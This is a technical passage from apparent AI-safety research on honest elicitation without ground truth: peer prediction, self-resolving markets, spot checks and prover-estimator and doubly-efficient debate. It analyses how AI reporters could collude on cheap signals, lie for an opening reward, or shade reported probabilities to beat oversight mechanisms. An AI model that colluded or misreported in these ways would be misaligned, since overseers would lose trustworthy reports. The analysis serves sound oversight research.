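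Peer prediction corrects this. If a reviewer says "favourable", the overseer forecasts a 0.85 probability that the other review is favourable, and if the reviewer says "unfavourable", a probability of 0.6. It then pays the reviewer that forecast's Brier score against the other review. A reviewer with an unfavourable impression expects a payment of 0.76 for reporting it honestly and 0.70 for lying, and one with a favourable impression expects 0.87 and 0.81. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, with an average payment of 0.85.

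But both reviewers can also say "favourable" without reading anything. The forecast is then 0.85, the other review is always favourable, and each reviewer scores 0.98. A reviewer who switched to "unfavourable" would score only 0.84, so this is also an equilibrium, and it gives higher scores than honesty. Gao and colleagues note that such uninformative equilibria are unavoidable in peer prediction, since a reviewer has no reason to use private information if nobody else does. Participants reported honestly in some experiments and colluded in another.

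Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) does not require the overseer to know these probabilities. Each respondent gives an answer, predicts how the others will answer, and is paid more if their answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. If the code isn't maintainable, about 60 percent of a large group of reviewers will have an unfavourable impression, but on average they will predict that only 30 percent do, so "unfavourable" earns the bonus. Honesty is guaranteed to be an equilibrium only if there are infinitely many respondents.

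Other mechanisms use many similar tasks to reward honesty more than blind agreement. One, by Shnayder and colleagues (2016), scores reviewers by how often their reports agree on the same task minus how often they agree across different tasks. Honest reviewers in the example agree 76 percent of the time on the same code and 68 percent on different code, so they score 0.08. Reviewers who always say "favourable" agree 100 percent of the time in both cases, so they score zero.

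This comparison assumes that each reviewer has only one signal to report. Suppose both reviewers instead say "favourable" whenever the file name has an even number of letters. If half of all file names do, the reviewers always agree on the same file and agree half the time on different files, so they earn 0.5 each without reading any code. Gao and colleagues prove that any mechanism of this kind that works without knowing how the signals are distributed is vulnerable to this. In some settings where honest work takes effort, every reporter earns more by coordinating on a signal that is easier to observe.

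### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, handle a single claim by letting forecasters report in sequence, each seeing the earlier reports. After each report the market ends with a fixed probability. The last forecast, R, then takes the place of the outcome. A forecaster who moved the market's probability from s to r earns

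R ln(r/s) + (1 − R) ln[(1 − r)/(1 − s)],

which is the market version of the log score with R in place of the truth. The last k forecasters get a flat fee, because they report too close to the end.

The gap of k reports is meant to limit how far a forecaster can mislead the later forecaster whose forecast is used to score it. In one example, the first forecaster should report either 0.49 or 0.99, depending on its evidence, and the only forecaster after it has very weak evidence. When the first forecaster's evidence supports 0.49, reporting that honestly gets it a log score of about −0.69 against the final forecast. If it falsely reports 0.99, the next forecaster believes it and also ends up near 0.99, so the first gets about −0.06. Enough independent evidence after the report makes this influence negligible.

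With a large enough k, honesty is an equilibrium. The proof assumes that forecasters share a prior, maximize their expected payment, and have signals that are independent given the truth and informative to some minimum degree. Everyone repeating the same number is still an equilibrium, but then only the first forecaster can improve on the previous number. The others earn zero, which is less than they would expect to earn from honesty. All forecasters could also swap "true" and "false", though Srinivasan and colleagues consider such coordination very unlikely.

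The market may need many forecasters. If every forecaster's evidence were as good as the reviewers' impressions, the paper's bound would require 33 further forecasters to keep a forecaster's belief within 0.01 of the final forecast it expects. This is a worst-case bound, so fewer may be enough in practice.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) classifies this design as sequential peer prediction. It is sceptical of ordinary markets that settle at their own final price, which it calls bubbles without a fundamental value. The organizers of one market on scientific replications settled at final prices, and the forecasts were 75 percent accurate, but the traders had expected to be paid according to real outcomes. The result doesn't show how people trade when they know their payments depend only on other traders' opinions.

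### Copies of one model

Copies of one model could easily supply the thirty-three forecasters, but copies given the same material are unlikely to meet the independence assumption. Random sampling can make their answers differ without giving any of them new evidence. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI outputs more correlated than human ones, and that optimization concentrates mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

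Correlated mistakes can even raise the payments. If two copies always form the same impression of the payroll code, the rule that subtracts agreement across tasks pays them 0.32 each instead of 0.08. Honest reporting remains an equilibrium, but the overseer may badly overrate the evidence if it treats the copies as independent. Ten independent favourable reviews would raise the probability that the code is maintainable from 0.8 to 0.9999, while ten favourable reviews from identical copies should raise it only to 0.9, the same as one review.

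Copies of a model can also coordinate on many easily observed signals, such as wording or formatting. An overseer can give the copies different files, tests or sources. This helps with gaps in what each copy saw, but not with a misunderstanding they all share. Models from different developers are a better choice, as long as the overseer measures how often they make the same mistakes on claims with known answers.

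### Labels that a report can't rewrite

The misleading forecaster in the market example profited by influencing the number that determined its own payment. The same can happen when an AI writes a long argument and a language model reads it, then decides both what to do and how good the advice was. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes separating these two decisions. The overseer may use every report to decide what to do, but bases each adviser's payment on a label produced without that adviser's report.

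For example, a company choosing a contractor to move its software to new servers can use all the contractors' plans, then pay the winner according to hidden tests, later audits or other people's assessments. The company must fix the procedure in advance and record each report's claims in a standard form. The adviser must not choose the evaluator, write the summary the evaluator reads or influence the marking criteria. Using separate prompts to one model doesn't guarantee this independence, because the adviser and evaluator may still share biases or retrieved documents.

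Some influence may leak through anyway. Let ε be the largest amount by which the actual procedure changes the probability of any result, compared with the intended independent one. If payments vary by at most L for a given report, leakage reduces the advantage of honesty by at most 2Lε. Half of this comes from changing the label and half from pandering to an evaluator who is already biased. Honesty is safe if its advantage under the independent label exceeds

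D + 2Lε,

where D is the most the adviser could gain from steering the decision itself.

Under the Brier score, L is 1 and a lie of size d lowers the expected score by d². With no stake in the decision and a leakage of 0.05, the guarantee covers only lies larger than about 0.32. Raising the payments can outweigh a fixed D, but it doesn't help with leakage, because the profit from manipulating the label grows at the same rate. Tests can reveal leakage but can't show that it is small when there are many possible labels. To ensure that it is small, Della Penna suggests adding noise that provably limits how much any single report can change the label.

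One way to label a subclaim that no one can settle is to use the majority view of the other advisers. Suppose eleven advisers each have independent evidence about a claim that is equally likely to be true or false, and each adviser's evidence is right 80 percent of the time. If payments between 0 and 1 depend only on the group's decision and the truth, each adviser gains at most 0.026 by being honest, because one report rarely changes the majority. Paying each adviser for matching the majority of the others raises that gain to 0.58.

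However, this label excludes only the adviser's own report. If the other ten all say "true", the adviser is still rewarded for matching them, and one developer's ten copies can outvote everyone else. Della Penna says the separation protects an incentive that some other mechanism has to supply, but doesn't prevent collusion or make the evaluator correct. If the judge is independent but biased, the reporter still does best by forecasting the judge's verdict.

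### Checking a few claims with an expert

Often a trusted expert could settle a claim that ordinary judges can't, but checking every such claim would be expensive. The overseer can instead send the expert a random few, score the reports on those, and pay a fixed amount for the rest. Gao and colleagues show that this can make careful, honest work a dominant strategy. They also consider adding peer-prediction payments on the unchecked claims. For every mechanism they examined that needs no knowledge of the signal distribution, they prove that these payments never reduce the number of checks needed to make honesty the best equilibrium for everyone.

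In the code review example, suppose the expert always knows whether the code is maintainable, and the overseer uses the formula that subtracts agreement across tasks. When checked, a careful reviewer earns 0.16 points on average, while one who goes by the file name earns nothing. If the effort of reading the code is equivalent to losing 0.016 points, checking just over 10 percent of reviews makes reading worthwhile. If the overseer also rewards agreement between reviewers on the unchecked files, reviewers who go by the file name earn 0.5 points on those files, while honest reviewers earn only 0.08. The overseer would then have to check about 75 percent of reviews to make honest work as worthwhile as this collusion.

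Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, reach a more favourable view of peer prediction by asking what share of tasks an overseer would have to check to motivate as much effort as peer prediction does. In simulations with 50 workers and 500 tasks, payments for simple agreement did better than checking 60 percent of tasks at one effort level. The version that subtracts agreement across tasks did slightly worse than checking 50 percent. But the simulations assume that workers honestly report what they see, so they measure how well the payments reward effort and leave out collusion on a signal that takes little effort to observe.

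For an AI reporter, collusion is the greater concern, and random expert checks are safer wherever an expert can settle the claim. The overseer can make up for checking rarely by scaling up the payments, as in "Conditional forecasts when reports decide which branch is checked". The same checks can show how often ordinary judges accept false claims, which the overseer needs to know to infer the reporter's beliefs from its forecasts of the judges' verdicts. But if the experts share the judges' bias, the reporter will learn to forecast the experts' verdicts instead.

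## Prover-estimator debate

If one leaf in a tree of a million is false, checking random leaves will rarely find it. In prover-estimator debate, an AI chooses which leaf to check. One AI, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims. A second AI, the estimator, assigns them probabilities, and the prover bets against any it thinks is wrong. The estimator never has to locate the error in an obfuscated argument. Doubly-efficient debate, an earlier protocol from 2024, also avoids obfuscation, but its debaters have to write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted a debate that follows one path down the tree and still doesn't reward obfuscation.

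Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol in June 2025, alongside a preprint whose main theorem contained an error. The error came from the definition of stability, the condition that an argument must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. The original definition used conditional probabilities. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and fixed it by using marginal probabilities instead. They coauthored the revised paper of July 2026, which also changed the payoffs.

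### The rules of a debate

The prover first answers the main question yes or no. The estimator states a probability for "yes", and the prover receives an opening reward proportional to the probability the estimator assigned to the prover's answer.

The prover then bets that the estimator's probability for the main claim is too high or too low, and splits the claim into q subclaims. The estimator reports a joint distribution over their truth values, from which the aggregator computes an implied probability for the main claim. If the prover bet "too low", its reward is the implied probability minus the estimator's earlier one. If it bet "too high", the sign is reversed.

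Next, the prover picks one subclaim and bets on whether its marginal probability is too high or too low. The players split and estimate that subclaim in the same way and continue until they reach a leaf. A human judges the claim at the leaf, and the verdict, 1 or 0, replaces the implied probability. The estimator loses whatever the prover wins.

Bets lower in the tree have more weight. A bet on a claim k levels above the leaves has weight (1/ρ)^k, where ρ is the stability bound, so a bet at a leaf has weight 1. Let w be the weight of both the opening reward and the bet on the main claim. In a tree with d levels of splitting, w = (1/ρ)^d.

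For the payroll change, ρ is 2 and there is one level, so w is 0.5. Suppose the prover answers that the release is safe and the estimator assigns that answer a probability of 0.6. The opening reward is 0.3. The prover bets that 0.6 is too low and splits C into A and B. The estimator reports the joint table from the first section, which again implies 0.6, so the prover gains nothing from the bet. If the table had implied 0.75, the prover would have gained 0.075. The prover then picks B, which has a probability of 0.7 in the table, and bets that this is too low. A human looks up the library version, and the prover gains 0.3 if B is true and loses 0.7 if it is false. If the prover also assigns B a probability of 0.7, its expected gain from this bet is zero.

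Each bet has to come before the estimator's next report. Otherwise the prover could read the winning side off the report.

The 2025 post had different payoffs. The prover could also declare an estimate correct and earn nothing from that round. Payoffs at each level had to be at least 1/ε times those at the level above, where ε was the size of error the argument had to tolerate. With ε at 0.1, payoffs grew at least tenfold per level.

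### How errors spread up the tree

Suppose every marginal probability in the estimator's report is within δ of the right answer, which is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. The split is stable with bound ρ if the implied probability of the claim being split is then within ρδ of that claim's right answer.

Suppose a claim is true if at least seven of its twelve subclaims are true, and eight of them are. The claim comes out false only if at least two of those eight come out false. If each has a probability of at most δ of coming out false, the expected number that do is at most 8δ, so the probability of two or more is at most 8δ/2 = 4δ. The other four subclaims can't make the claim come out false, because mistaking them for true only enlarges the majority. So ρ is 4, and the same argument gives 4 for any number of subclaims of which two thirds are true. If the claim instead requires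 all q subclaims to be true, their errors can add up to qδ, so ρ = q.

| Aggregator | True subclaims out of 12 | Errors needed to reverse the answer | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Most true" | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| "Most true" | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| "Most true" | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| "All true" | 12 | 1 | 12 |

The same aggregator can therefore be robust for one claim and fragile for another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to sensitivity analysis in a meta-analysis, where researchers drop one study at a time and see whether the conclusion changes.

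An estimator can reach these bounds by treating the subclaims' truth values as correlated. Suppose all twelve subclaims are true and the aggregator is "most true". The estimator assigns a probability of 0.8 to all twelve being true and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the patterns in which exactly six are false. Each subclaim then has a marginal probability of 0.9, but the claim has a probability of only 0.8. If the estimator had treated the subclaims as independent with the same marginals, the claim's probability would have been 0.9995.

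This example also shows how much the choice between conditionals and marginals matters. The 2025 definition covered only reports in which every conditional probability is close to the right answer, whatever the values of the earlier subclaims. If each is within 0.1, the error on the main claim is at most 0.0005, so the argument appears to shrink errors by a factor of nearly 200. The correlated report falls outside that definition because it gives the next subclaim a probability of only 0.55 once one subclaim is false. Yet all its marginals are within 0.1 of the right answer, and its error on the main claim is 0.2.

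With marginals, ρ can't be below 1 for any claim whose answer depends on its subclaims, because the estimator can always put probability δ on a pattern that reverses the answer and the rest on the correct pattern. The 2025 post gave an example in which an estimator who believes each subclaim with probability 0.9 should believe the main claim with probability 0.95. No split can guarantee that if the estimator can correlate its doubts about the subclaims.

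### Why an honest prover can win

The completeness theorem covers a prover that knows the right answer to every claim in the tree and can split each one stably. Such a prover earns at least w on average, however much computing power the estimator has.

Suppose the main claim is true, the tree has two levels and ρ is 4. The weights are 1/16 for the main claim, 1/4 for its subclaims and 1 for the leaves. The estimator lies by giving the main claim a probability of 0.2. To keep its next report consistent with that, it has to be wrong by at least 0.2 about some subclaim, because the error can grow at most fourfold on the way up. The prover picks that subclaim. If the estimator wants to stay consistent again, it must be wrong by at least 0.05 about some leaf. The smallest errors that keep up the lie produce these payoffs:

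| Estimator becomes honest | Main claim | Chosen subclaim | Chosen leaf | Prover's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| At the subclaims | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| At the leaves | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Never | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.0625 |

In the last row, the prover gets an opening reward of 0.2/16 = 0.0125, nothing from the first two bets, and 0.05 when the human confirms the leaf. Each step down the tree can cut the estimator's error to a quarter, but it also multiplies the stakes by four, so delay doesn't help.

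The general proof adds up the same payments. Let gₖ be the right answer to the claim at height k, pₖ the estimator's earlier probability for it, and eₖ the distance between them. The prover bets in the direction of the right answer and always pursues the subclaim with the largest error, which is eₖ₋₁. By stability, the newly implied probability is within ρeₖ₋₁ of gₖ, so the bet wins at least eₖ − ρeₖ₋₁. Multiplying by the weight ρ^(−k) gives

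ρ^(−k)·eₖ − ρ^(−(k−1))·eₖ₋₁.

The second term has the same size as the first term one level down, so the two cancel in the sum. After the last split, what remains is

ρ^(−d)·e_d − e₀.

At the leaf, the estimator loses e₀ to the prover on the human's verdict, which cancels the last term. The prover therefore wins at least ρ^(−d)·e_d from the bets. Adding the opening reward of ρ^(−d)·(1 − e_d) gives a total of at least ρ^(−d), which is w.

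This proof holds only if the human's verdict at the leaf is right and the prover knows which of the estimator's probabilities is furthest off. It gives no guarantee for a prover that has good reason to believe the main claim but can't answer the subclaims.

### Why a lying prover gains almost nothing

The estimator's side is harder to prove because its strategy has to work without solving problems that neither player can solve. Suppose Alice, the prover, claims that x is prime, Bob is the estimator, and, for simplicity, a human can check each of her ten intervals directly. Bob knows that x is composite, so he gives her claim a probability of 0 and she gets no opening reward. He then reports a joint distribution in which exactly one subclaim is false and each has a marginal probability of 0.9 of being true, so the implied probability that x is prime is still 0.

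Alice can now bet on any interval. If she says that 0.9 is too low, she wins 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, for an average of zero. Betting "too high" also averages zero, so Bob no longer loses the debate by failing to find the factor.

The general version of Bob's strategy uses outcome indistinguishability, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021. A test is a function that takes a question, a pattern of truth values for its subclaims and the estimator's report, and returns a number between −1 and 1. The estimator's reports are indistinguishable from the truth, to within δ, if replacing the true patterns with patterns drawn from the reports changes the average result of every test in some class by less than δ. The class here contains everything that the prover could compute with little compute in a debate, such as its choice of branch and the payoff of its bets.

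Suppose 700 of 1,000 leaf claims are true. If the prover can't tell the true claims from the false ones, it can't distinguish a report of 0.7 for each claim from the truth. But if the prover can pick out 200 claims of which 190 are true, it earns 0.25 per claim by betting that 0.7 is too low for them. The estimator only has to account for differences between claims that the prover could use against it, so in this case it has to report 0.95 for those 200 claims and about 0.64 for the rest.

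Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound the prover's winnings by replacing the estimator's numbers with the truth in two steps. A bet pays the difference between the newly implied probability and the earlier one. Indistinguishability of the new report means that replacing the implied probability with the right answer changes the average payment by less than δ. The remaining bet is on whether the earlier probability was above or below the right answer, and indistinguishability of the earlier report limits its average payment to less than δ as well. Each round therefore pays the prover less than 2δ on average.

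The opening reward needs separate treatment, because it pays the prover for agreeing with the estimator, whoever is right. If the estimator's opening probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth, the prover agrees with them about as often as it agrees with the truth. So if it answers a fraction c of the questions correctly, its opening reward averages about wc. Adding everything up, the soundness theorem says that for every prover strategy there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff to

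wc + η,

where η collects the small errors from all the rounds. The theorem doesn't assume stability, so it also covers a dishonest prover that chooses the most delicate split it can find.

In the preprint, when the human at a leaf has to judge evidence from the prover, such as one line of a long calculation, the overseer requests it from a copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate. All the possible answers then belong to one consistent calculation. If the prover could write the line after seeing the estimator's probabilities, it could change the facts during the debate, and the leaf would have no fixed truth value for those probabilities to match.

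### An estimator that exists but that no one can build this way

The proof constructs the estimator by online gradient descent. The estimator starts by giving every pattern of truth values the same probability. If some test can distinguish its reports from the truth by at least δ, the procedure shifts the reports in the direction the test indicates, rescales them into valid probabilities and looks for another test. A standard bound on the errors of gradient descent limits the number of corrections. The finished estimator only repeats those corrections, each of which calls the prover's strategy, so its size is limited relative to the prover's.

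Nobody can run this procedure, because each step compares the reports with the true answers to the subclaims, which the overseer doesn't have. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but training would have to find one. In the comments on the 2025 post, Jacob Pfau said that this kind of existence result might be too weak to matter in practice.

The limit on the estimator's size is also generous. It contains a factor of 2^(3q), because the estimator has to represent a probability for each of the 2^q patterns. This factor is 64 with two subclaims per split, 32,768 with five, and 1,073,741,824 with ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a constant that doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so by their measure the estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover. For a developer, though, a constant of a billion is prohibitive.

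The size also grows with the inverse square of the permitted error η, which must be small compared with w. In a tree with ten subclaims per split, six levels and ρ = 4, w is 1/4,096. Setting η to one percent of w multiplies the bound by a further 170 billion or so. These are worst-case figures, and a neural network may find good probabilities with far less computation, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

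Narrower splits take much less computation. Suppose each claim depends on a majority of three subclaims, all of them true. Then ρ is 1.5, and the factor 2^(3q) is only 512. With thirteen levels, the tree has 1.6 million leaves and w is about 1/195.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

The two theorems combine into a result about Stackelberg equilibria in which the prover commits first. Suppose that, for nearly all questions, the prover knows the right answer and has a stable argument for it. If it answers a fraction γ of the questions wrongly, the estimator has a reply that limits the prover's payoff to w(1 − γ) + η. The prover could get about w by switching to honesty, but at an equilibrium it can't gain much by switching, so γw can be only slightly larger than η. When all the tolerances are set in proportion to a small number ε, the prover's answer is correct with probability above 1 −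 5ε, or above 95 percent if ε is 0.01.

That figure is an average over the distribution of questions used in training. The theorem allows the wrong answers to be concentrated on the questions that matter most, and the payoff from a single debate is weak evidence of whether its answer was right.

The prover's average payoff over many debates is a useful gauge of progress. If it is close to w and the estimator is playing nearly as well as it could, the prover must be answering most questions correctly. But a high payoff may mean that the estimator is weak. And because w is small, measuring the average takes many debates. If payoffs vary from debate to debate with a standard deviation of 0.1 and w is 1/4,096, it takes about 170,000 debates to bring the standard error down to w.

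### What the estimator's numbers mean

The payoff in prover-estimator debate doesn't justify reading the estimator's reported probabilities as its beliefs, because the payoff is linear in the reported probability and so is not a strictly proper score. A one-round calculation, which is not taken from the paper, shows the effect of this linearity.

Suppose the estimator reports probability p for a leaf claim that a human will check. The estimator actually assigns the claim probability b, and the prover assigns it probability m. The prover bets "too high" if p is above m and "too low" if p is below m. The estimator expects to gain b − p in the first case and p − b in the second. When b is above m, the estimator therefore does best by reporting just above m, which gives it an expected gain of almost b − m, while honestly reporting b gives it an expected gain of zero.

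With b = 0.7 and m = 0.5, the figures are:

| Report | Prover's bet | Estimator's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | Too low | −0.21 |
| 0.51 | Too high | 0.19 |
| 0.60 | Too high | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | Too high | 0 |
| 0.80 | Too high | −0.10 |

If the estimator is less confident than the prover, its best report is just below m instead. Suppose the estimator has learned that the production servers run an old library and gives B a probability of 0.3, while the prover still believes 0.8. The estimator's best report is about 0.79. The prover bets that this is too low, and the estimator expects to win 0.49. An overseer who took 0.79 as the estimator's opinion would miss what the estimator knows about the servers.

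An estimator that is unsure of the prover's belief m will compromise. If it thinks m is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, its best report is halfway between its own belief and 0.5. For example, an estimator with a belief of 0.7 would report 0.6.

The protocol thus elicits a number that the prover cannot profitably bet against. The soundness proof also requires this property, since indistinguishability is a condition on what the prover can detect. When both players have the same belief, the number equals that belief, and even small lies are penalized substantially: a report that is off by 0.05 loses 0.05, compared with 0.0025 under the Brier score. Training may also make the players' beliefs more similar, because a prover that keeps losing bets on claims about libraries has reason to revise its estimates.

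The protocol's output is the prover's answer, so the estimator's reports can serve their purpose there without being honest. An overseer who wants to use the reports for something else, such as deciding which part of the software to test, needs to give the estimator a separate incentive to be honest. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained their estimator on a Brier score instead of the zero-sum payoff. The section "What language models do under these incentives" describes the results.

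### True arguments that fail

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020, praised the formal work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of the problem. Barnes had always seen the difficulty as one of completeness. An overseer can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to do this and still accept the honest arguments that look the same. Barnes said the protocol does not solve the original examples.

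The objection was that stability excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate. Such arguments include every conjunction, such as a mathematical proof, which fails if a single step is wrong. Suppose a true claim rests on ten true subclaims under "all true", with six levels of splitting, and the overseer has set ρ to 4. The estimator can assign the main claim a probability of 0 and report that exactly one subclaim is false, as Bob did with the ten intervals. Its probability for each subclaim is then off by only 0.1. Doing the same at every level reduces the error at the leaf to one in a million, and the honest prover earns 0.4 percent of the w it would have earned with a stable argument.

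The revised definition makes the exclusion a matter of degree. An overseer who sets ρ to 10 can accept this conjunction, and the completeness proof then holds. But w falls to 10^(−6), one over the number of leaves, so the incentive is about as weak as if the overseer checked one leaf at random. With ρ at 4, w is 1/4,096, and with ρ at 2, it is 1/64. Barnes made a related point in the comments, that stability trades off against compactness and that the important factor is how quickly a walk down the tree produces evidence about which debater is lying.

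Irving agreed with Barnes's overall assessment and added a third requirement for which arguments qualify. Besides the argument being stable and compact, the prover must be able to answer the claims it makes. Without this requirement, one could make almost any computation stable by rewriting it in an algebraic form that has plenty of redundant evidence but whose parts nobody can evaluate.

Pfau pushed back more, arguing that many people had feared obfuscated arguments could make a debate endorse false claims. Learning of a protocol that can fail only by rejecting true claims should significantly change those people's views. Both are right about the theorem, but they disagree about how much an overseer loses when it has to reject honest arguments. That loss depends on how often important questions have stable honest arguments.

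Brown-Cohen and Irving's post gave independent evidence as one source of stable arguments. If a human judgement has enough independent support, the prover can replace it with a majority vote over the pieces of evidence, much as von Neumann built reliable circuits from unreliable parts. With marginals, this doesn't fix a conjunction. Suppose the prover backs each of ten subclaims with a large group of supporting claims, all true, and lets the majority decide. The estimator can still report a small probability that half of some group is wrong, without saying which group. The combined bound is then 20, twice that of the plain conjunction. The prover does better with an argument whose conclusion still holds if whole subclaims fail, as when several unrelated tests and reviews all indicate that the software works.

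How often such arguments exist is an empirical question. Barnes thought that the honest debaters in the 2020 experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. She also cited cases where no compact argument seems available, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without parallel texts. Pfau suggested testing debaters on questions like whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where only the debaters can see the proof. Irving said that most experiments since 2020 had lacked the statistical power to detect obfuscation. Barnes wanted future experiments to test whether well-trained judges reach the right answer very reliably, not just whether they beat a baseline.

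Buhl and colleagues build their safety case on this protocol but leave the evidence for stability blank. In their account, an unstable question gets no answer, so instability makes the system less useful but not unsafe. They worry more about false claims that survive the full tree. A prover might use "valid input" to mean any positive salary in one subclaim and anything the payroll form accepts in another. Each leaf could then be true as the human judge reads it, even though the leaves together don't support the conclusion. An estimator that noticed the switch and gave the leaves low probabilities would lose its bets, because the judge would confirm whichever leaf came up. Some debate protocols catch this by cross-examining a debater about other branches, but prover-estimator debate has no such step.

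### The estimator must know what the prover knows

A commenter on the 2025 post asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have access to the same heuristics, which the paper models as a shared set of functions that either can call. In practice they might be the same model, with the estimator able to read the prover's reasoning or context. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, Irving expected it to find arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

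The opening reward can favor a lie when the prover knows of a flaw that the estimator misses. Suppose the prover wrote the payroll change and knows that it fails on one rare input, while the estimator sees ordinary code and gives the release a 0.95 probability of being safe. With w at 0.5, the prover's opening reward is 0.475 for answering "safe" and 0.025 for answering "unsafe". Both answers leave the prover the same later bets, so lying gains it 0.45. The soundness theorem rules this out by letting the estimator call the prover's strategy, and a developer has to reproduce that access with real models. Even with that access, the estimator has to adapt to the prover's strategy, whereas an honest debater in the protocol described in "Debates that check by random sampling" does not.

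## Debates that check by random sampling

The estimator in prover-estimator debate has to find probabilities that one particular prover can't beat. Two other protocols have weaker requirements. In the first, a debater states probabilities that only have to be nearly right, and in the second, no one states probabilities.

### Probabilities with a tolerance

The first is doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) for debaters with limited computing power and a judge with far less. In the simplest version, Alice writes out her entire argument, Bob points to a step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can't hide an error from Bob, because every step is simple enough for him to check.

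People often disagree about a step, so the full version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, and one step is to decide whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. Alice reports a probability of 0.75 that a human rater would say it does, given the answers already recorded for earlier steps. Separate copies of Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers, keeps the fractional part, and records "flawed" if the result is at most 0.75. The draw is fair as long as at least one of the two numbers is random.

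Bob can stop the debate at any step and challenge Alice's probability. The judge then puts that one question to many raters, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her number. If Bob never objects, the last recorded answer decides the debate.

The width of the tolerance depends on how much small errors can change the probability of the final answer. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing every rater probability by at most ε changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kε. If the final answer is the majority of the answers to 101 questions, each of which splits raters evenly, K is about 8. If the final answer is yes only when all of 100 questions get a yes, and raters almost always answer yes to each, K is about 100.

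The judge's tolerance is 1/(600K). It has to shrink as K grows because Alice could bias every report slightly in her own favour. The proof shows that, against an honest Bob, the errors that matter are at most 1/(150K) per step, so together they change the final probability by less than 1/150. If the full computation gives the right answer more than two thirds of the time, the honest debater wins at least three fifths of the debates. The overseer can then repeat the debate and take the majority result.

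Narrow tolerances require enormous samples. With K = 1, the tolerance is 0.0017 and the protocol requires about 20 million ratings. The proof's constants are larger than necessary, but estimating a share near 0.75 to within 0.0017 with 99 percent confidence would still take about 450,000 ratings. The sample grows with K², not with the length of the argument. But for a majority vote on T evenly split questions, K is about 0.8√T, so the sample grows in proportion to T and the judge has no fewer questions to answer than if asked all T.

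The protocol does not penalize Alice for misreporting a probability within the tolerance. Her payoff depends only on whether she wins, and since the protocol draws each recorded answer from her stated probability, she gains a little by shading it. The distortion is too small to affect most verdicts, but Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can use this freedom for other purposes and still win.

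The larger drawback is the length of the argument Alice must write out. A tree with 99 subclaims per split and three levels has 970,299 leaves. Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate would cut the judge's work on such a tree to one question, but the debaters would still have to work through the whole tree.

### True-or-false answers and a random draw

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 follows a single path down the tree. Everyone agrees on an aggregator, a depth d and a limit ρ on sensitivity. Alice answers the main question, and each round then goes as follows:

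1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and states "true" or "false" for each. If the aggregator doesn't turn these answers into the one she gave for the current claim, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation, and the debate moves to that subclaim.

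At a leaf, a human judges the claim. Alice wins if the verdict matches her answer.

Suppose Alice says that a modelling assumption is justified because most of the 99 papers in the field support it, and she marks 66 of them as supporting it. If the assumption isn't justified, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 answers are false. Without knowing anything about the papers, Bob can pick one of the 66 answers at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, slightly more than a quarter, of picking a false one.

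If Alice had marked only 50 papers, a single false answer could reverse the result, and Bob might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. With ρ set to 4, Alice would lose for making such a delicate argument.

### Fractional block sensitivity

The sensitivity measure comes from query complexity, the study of how many inputs an algorithm must read. Call a set of subclaims a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them reverses the aggregator's output. Give each sensitive block S a weight w(S) of zero or more, so that the blocks containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible:

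maximize Σ w(S), with Σ w(S) ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain i, for every subclaim i.

This is a linear program, so it has a dual with the same optimal value. The dual gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more:

minimize Σ tᵢ, with Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the subclaims in S, for every sensitive block S.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first problem as packing blocks together and the second as hitting every block. Bob solves the second problem and draws subclaim i with probability tᵢ divided by the sum of all the t values.

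For the 66 supporting papers, the smallest sensitive blocks are the sets of 17 papers. If each of the 66 papers has a weight of 1/17, every sensitive block has a weight of at least 1, and the total weight of all the papers is 66/17, or about 3.88. In the first problem, spreading equal weight over all the sets of 17 reaches the same total, so both solutions are optimal.

Under "all true", if Alice marks all q subclaims as true, each one is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is q. If she instead says the main claim is false and marks one subclaim as false, that subclaim is the only sensitive block and the sensitivity is 1. The protocol therefore makes a conjunction harder to defend than to refute.

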